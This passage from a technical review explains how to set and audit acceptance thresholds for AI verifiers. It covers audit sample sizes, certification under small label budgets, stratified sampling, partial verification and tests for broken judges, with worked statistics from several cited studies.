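Label-free thresholds seem to work best when the verifier has independent evidence, the score separates correct outputs from incorrect ones well, the inputs are stable, and the system makes few confident errors that its checks also make. Experiments directly support some of these conditions, and others are inferences from comparing studies.

Experiments show the value of independent evidence most clearly. When Polat and colleagues asked models to criticise and revise their own answers without a database, the error rate for formulas changed by at most one percentage point. A longer method, in which the models wrote and answered their own checking questions, lowered the rate from 21.7% to 18.8%. Corrections from the database lowered it to about 4%, so the extra checking steps can't explain most of the gain. Because the experiment tested corrections, applying its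 result to acceptance thresholds is an inference.

The need for discrimination follows from its definition. Experiments also show that discrimination can vary widely between tasks, even for the same model and method, so a score that worked on one task may not work on a new one.

Experiments also show that changing the inputs can undo a calibration. When Tan and colleagues fitted temperatures for Llama-3.1-8B on one question set and used them on another, the average calibration error rose by about 0.09, from roughly 0.06. The error of BaseCal's faster version hardly changed when they moved it between sets, but it already averaged about 0.20. These tests compared separate question sets, so we can only infer that a label-free threshold would stay reliable in daily use as long as the inputs didn't change.

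The evidence about shared errors is less direct. Polat and colleagues found that samples usually disagreed when models gave wrong formulas for rare compounds, and an agreement check caught 86% of those errors. They had predicted that models would repeat the same wrong formula, which would hide the error from the check. Qwen3 4B did repeat its wrong answers to trivia questions. These results suggest that agreement works when a model's mistakes differ from one sample to the next. This is an inference, because neither study varied the number of shared errors while keeping everything else the same.

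Without labels, an operator can judge whether evidence is independent by examining how the verifier works, and can monitor many changes in the inputs. Measuring shared errors and how well the verifier separates correct outputs from incorrect ones requires at least some ground-truth labels.

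## How many true labels does it take to check a threshold?

An audit of a threshold can be small. If a trusted checker marks 59 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors, the operator can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all accepted answers are wrong. A sample of 59 is enough whether the system has accepted ten thousand answers or ten million.

### Where the number 59 comes from

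Suppose exactly 5% of accepted answers are wrong. Each randomly chosen answer then has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that $n$ of them are all correct is $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n = 59$, where it is 4.85%. With a higher error rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. In general, to support a limit of α on the error with a chance δ of being misled, an audit with no errors needs

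$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With δ at 5%, the number of answers needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. A limit of 10% takes 29 answers, and a limit of 1% takes 299.

A good threshold often fails this audit. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 59 has only a 30% chance of containing no errors. An operator can allow for a few errors by marking more answers. Each row below supports the same claim, that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong, with 95% confidence.

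| Errors allowed | Answers to mark | Chance of passing if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The operator has to choose a row before marking any answers. If they plan to mark 59, find one error and carry on to 93, the threshold has two chances to pass. A threshold with a true error rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time.

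### Which answers to mark

The sample has to come from the accepted answers because the claim is about them. Labeling a random sample of all answers wastes labels on rejected ones. If the system accepts 40% of its answers, it takes about 148 labels to get 59 on accepted ones.

The audited answers must also be a random sample of the accepted ones. Suppose a tenth of accepted answers are long and 60% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the short ones. The error rate among accepted answers is then 6.9%. If the auditor checks only short answers because they take less time, an audit of 59 answers has a 55% chance of finding no errors, compared with 1.5% for a random sample of the same size.

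The operator has to fix the threshold before drawing the sample. Someone who tries many thresholds on the same marked answers and keeps the one with the fewest errors tends to pick one that did well partly by chance. The usual remedies are to mark a fresh sample or to require stronger evidence for each threshold tried. Changing the model, or letting it retry rejected answers, also changes which answers get accepted, so it requires a new audit. Selective Strong Verification avoids separate audits by checking some accepted answers at random as it runs.

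### Certifying a threshold with a small budget

Choosing a threshold takes more labels than checking one. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) measured how often an operator with few labels could do both at once. The tests used seven small open models, 67 to 158 marked maths problems per model, and several scores for predicting whether a solution was correct.

The standard method searches for the lowest cut-off that meets the target, using an exact binomial upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed error. With no errors among $n$ answers, this limit is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, the earlier formula rearranged. The method tests up to 20 cut-offs and divides the allowed chance of a mistake, here 10%, equally among them.

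Dividing the 10% increases the number of labels needed. Supporting a 5% limit then takes at least 104 marked answers above the threshold, all of them correct, and four of the seven models had fewer than 104 marked answers in total. Checking one threshold fixed in advance would take 45 at the same confidence. An operator who already has a threshold from a label-free method therefore needs fewer labels to test it than to search for a better one.

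A looser target, an error rate no higher than Qwen3-8B's own rate of about 9%, was also hard to meet. Balaji had 74 marked answers, about seven of them wrong. Certifying that target would have required 58 error-free answers above the cut-off, so all seven errors would have had to be among the 16 lowest-scoring answers. That is hard to achieve with a score whose AUROC is only about 0.6.

When the target error rate was three-quarters of each model's own error rate, the method certified a threshold in only 10% of trials on average, and accepted 5% of answers.

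Certificates that are rarely issued can also be unreliable, because the 10% limit on mistakes applies to all trials, including those in which the method accepts nothing and so can't be wrong. If a method certifies a threshold in only 10% of trials, every one of its certificates could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In one simulation with 78 marked answers, the method issued a certificate in 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In most of the settings tested, though, the median excess for wrong certificates was only 4% to 12% of the target, so with a target of 10%, the true rate would have been about 11%.

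Balaji also tested a better method, which fixes its list of thresholds using separate training data:

1. It starts at a threshold strict enough to be promising but loose enough to accept the number of answers that certification needs.
2. It tests that threshold using the full 10% chance of a mistake.
3. If the threshold passes, it tests the next looser one in the same way.
4. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

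The method can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on its path passes. This happens at most 10% of the time, so the method doesn't have to divide the 10%. It certified a threshold in 28% of trials instead of 10%, and average coverage rose from 5% to 16%.

The number of labels the better method needs depends heavily on how well the score ranks answers. In simulations with a 16% error rate and a 12% target, when the score had an AUROC of 0.76, about 200 marked problems were usually enough to produce a certificate, and about 500 were enough for the system to accept half of all answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 marked problems weren't enough to accept half.

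A certificate also applies only to the kind of question used to obtain it. When Balaji applied thresholds set by the standard method to other sets of questions, the error among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new questions were harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 cases where they were easier.

### What ten labels can do

Ten labels can improve a badly placed threshold, but they can't certify it. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, to detect problems such as flattery, invented claims and privacy violations in other models' outputs. The threshold determines which outputs to flag. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of problems flagged with the share of flags that are right, and has a perfect score of 1.

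| How the threshold was set | Median F1 on 31 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.706 |
| Fitted to 10 random labels | 0.793 |
| Fitted to 20 random labels | 0.797 |
| Fitted to half the labels, tested on the other half | 0.822 |
| Best possible, chosen using every label | 0.849 |

Ten labels closed about 60% of the gap between the default threshold and the best one, and another ten added almost nothing. Guo and colleagues also tried a label-free correction that uses Jev's scores to estimate how common each problem is and adjusts the probabilities to match. It lowered the median F1 to between 0.571 and 0.690, depending on the starting estimate.

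Much of the improvement came from four benchmarks on which Jev ranked outputs well but seldom gave a probability above 0.5. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, fitting a threshold to ten labels typically lowered F1 by 0.025. Even thresholds fitted to half of the labels did worse than the default of 0.5 on six of the 31 benchmarks, and no better than flagging everything on another four.

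An operator might therefore use ten labels to check whether a threshold is obviously wrong, and keep the default unless another threshold does much better. Ten labels are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If ten randomly chosen accepted answers are all correct, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers is still 26%.

### Spreading an audit across confidence levels

An operator can get more from the same number of labels by using the model's confidence to organise the sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tests a method that sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, marks a random sample from each group and weights the results by group size:

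$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is group $j$'s share of all answers and $\hat\theta_j$ is the share of its marked answers that are correct. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because the labels supply each group's accuracy. The method improves precision if accuracy differs between groups.

The researchers simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on which its accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels, marking the same number of answers from every group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Marking each group in proportion to its size reduced this to 2.46 points. Knowing in advance how much correctness varied within each group would have reduced it only slightly more, to 2.41 points.

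A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling saved roughly a fifth of the labels. Equal sampling was much worse than plain random sampling, which ignores confidence. It was only about as accurate as a plain random sample of 75, because it used many of its labels on small groups that barely affected the total.

These figures are for overall accuracy. To estimate the error among accepted answers, the operator would form the groups from accepted answers only.

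### Skipping labels that can't change the threshold

Some labels can't affect the threshold, so the operator doesn't need them. In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to systems that return a ranked list of candidates, such as possible solutions to a maths problem. The threshold is the number of candidates to return, which must be large enough that the list usually contains an acceptable one.

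In their example, an operator has five test questions and wants the shortest list that contains an acceptable candidate for at least four of them. The first acceptable candidate ranks first for one question, second for three, and tenth for the last. Going through each question's candidates in order until one is acceptable takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 10 = 17 checks.

Their method checks the first candidate for all five questions, then the second candidate for the four still unresolved. After these nine checks, it has found an acceptable candidate for four questions, so the list length must be two, regardless of where the first acceptable candidate for the fifth question appears.

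The method always finds the same threshold as complete checking. Across five main tests, it used 15% to 82% fewer checks than going through the questions one at a time and stopping as soon as the threshold was certain. The largest reduction was on maths solutions from a small Llama model, where the average fell from 8,385 checks to 1,523. Yu and colleagues prove that when the required success rate is high and some finite list length meets it, the method uses less than twice the minimum number of checks that could have settled the threshold. If no finite length is enough, checking one question at a time can take fewer checks.

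The proof assumes that every check gives the right verdict. One wrong verdict could change the threshold, and the method doesn't collect extra labels that might reveal the mistake.

### Saving experts from wrong answers

In some fields, correct answers are rare and an expert must review everything the system accepts. The threshold then has two jobs, to keep nearly all the correct answers and to spare the expert as many wrong ones as possible. With $p$, $a$ and $r$ again standing for the share of correct answers, the false-accept rate and the false-reject rate, the expert reads an average of

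$$1+\frac{(1-p)\,a}{p\,(1-r)}$$

answers for each correct one found.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, reduce $a$ while holding $r$ below a chosen cap. A language model first searches for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter. A validator, which is a separate language model call, then judges 16 times whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's rejection score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts for any suspected error. This works better than judging the whole solution at once, probably because checking a specific suspected error is easier than finding one.

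With a 5% cap on false rejects, this method rejected 70.4% of wrong solutions to university competition problems, compared with 38.4% for a vote among 16 ordinary checks by the same model. If 5% of solutions were correct, an expert would read about 7 solutions for each correct one instead of about 13. On average across the tests, the method reduced the number of wrong solutions needing review by 46%, or by 57% when the validator was trained.

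The 5% cap held in these tests but isn't guaranteed on new solutions, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers on which they reported the results. An operator could test the cap by fixing a threshold and applying it to 59 randomly chosen correct solutions. If it accepts all of them, the arithmetic from the start of this section gives a false-reject rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Finding 59 correct solutions may be difficult in the fields where the method is most useful.

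### Correcting for a verifier's known errors

Labels can also go towards measuring a verifier's error rates for the pass-rate correction described earlier, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the earlier checker, which passed 95% of correct answers, 20% of wrong ones and 65% overall, the correction recovers the true share of correct answers:

$$\frac{0.65-0.20}{0.95-0.20} = 60\%.$$

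The result depends on three measurements, each with its own sampling error, and dividing by 0.75 makes those errors larger. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives an approximate formula for the variance:

$$\frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{M}+\frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,a(1-a)}{n_0}\right].$$

Here $s$ is the share of correct answers that pass, $q$ is the pass rate and $M$ is the number of automatic verdicts. The operator measured $s$ on $n_1$ correct answers and $a$ on $n_0$ wrong ones. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the estimate of 60% has a typical error of 3.4 points. Marking 200 random answers without any verifier would give a typical error of 3.5 points.

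The same number of labels leaves a larger error when the verifier is weaker. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions that include images, GPT-5.5 passed 84.4% of other models' correct answers and 40.2% of their wrong ones. At these rates, if 60% of answers were correct, the same 200 labels would leave a typical error of at least 6.6 points, no matter how many verdicts the operator collected.

The researchers compared measuring the verifier's error rates with marking answers directly, using 56 pairs of models on each of two question sets. Measuring the error rates needed fewer labels in 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The comparison favoured the verifier, because it allowed unlimited free verdicts and ignored the effort of finding enough correct and wrong answers to label. For most operators, marking answers directly is simpler and at least as precise.

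### Testing the verifier itself

An operator can catch some broken verifiers without any labels. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) describe a language model that their company's platform used to score the diversity of training data. The model was supposed to give a lower score if a few tasks dominated the data. The deployed version gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was. Nobody had noticed because the model always returned a score and never reported an error.

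In 9 of the 37 configurations tested, which varied the prompt, model and data, the judge gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance. All nine used the smallest of the three judge models. Given identical inputs, the two larger models gave scores that changed with the imbalance.

Wang and Qi recommend deleting the property that a verifier is supposed to measure and checking whether its score changes. When they removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt, the deployed judge still returned 0.250. The test takes only a few calls, and like the altered claims in JuryProbe, its test cases are easy to make. They fixed the problem with a more specific instruction to give at most 0.10 if one task made up more than half the data. The judge did so in 30 of 30 runs, compared with 0 of 30 under the original wording.

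A score that passes the deletion test may still lead to the wrong verdict. To measure how often verdicts are right, Wang and Qi compare them with those of a trusted reference and calculate the Matthews correlation, which they call verifier strength:

$$\sigma = \frac{AD-BC}{\sqrt{(A+B)(A+C)(D+B)(D+C)}}.$$

$A$ is the number of correct answers accepted, $B$ the number of wrong answers accepted, $C$ the number of correct answers rejected, and $D$ the number of wrong answers rejected. A strength of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference. A verifier that accepts everything has a strength of 0, even if most of its verdicts are right because most answers are correct.

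Two verifiers can have almost the same strength and make opposite kinds of mistake. Wang and Qi tested a language-model judge and a program that compared an agent's actions with a reference list, using simulated airline customer-service tasks. The trusted reference was mainly a check of the final state of the airline's database. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Language-model judge | Action comparison |
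|---|---|---|
| Correct runs accepted | 30 of 38 | 30 of 34 |
| Wrong runs accepted | 4 of 42 | 8 of 38 |
| Strength | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Error among accepted | 12% | 21% |

Their strengths were similar, but the error among accepted runs was almost twice as high for the action comparison. An operator therefore needs to record the false-accept and false-reject rates separately.

The table also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the judge's 80 runs were four attempts at each of 20 tasks, and all four of its false accepts came from one task. Allowing for this repetition, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's strength ran from 0.36 to 1.00. An audit that includes several answers to one question has the same weakness, so 59 labels should cover 59 different questions.
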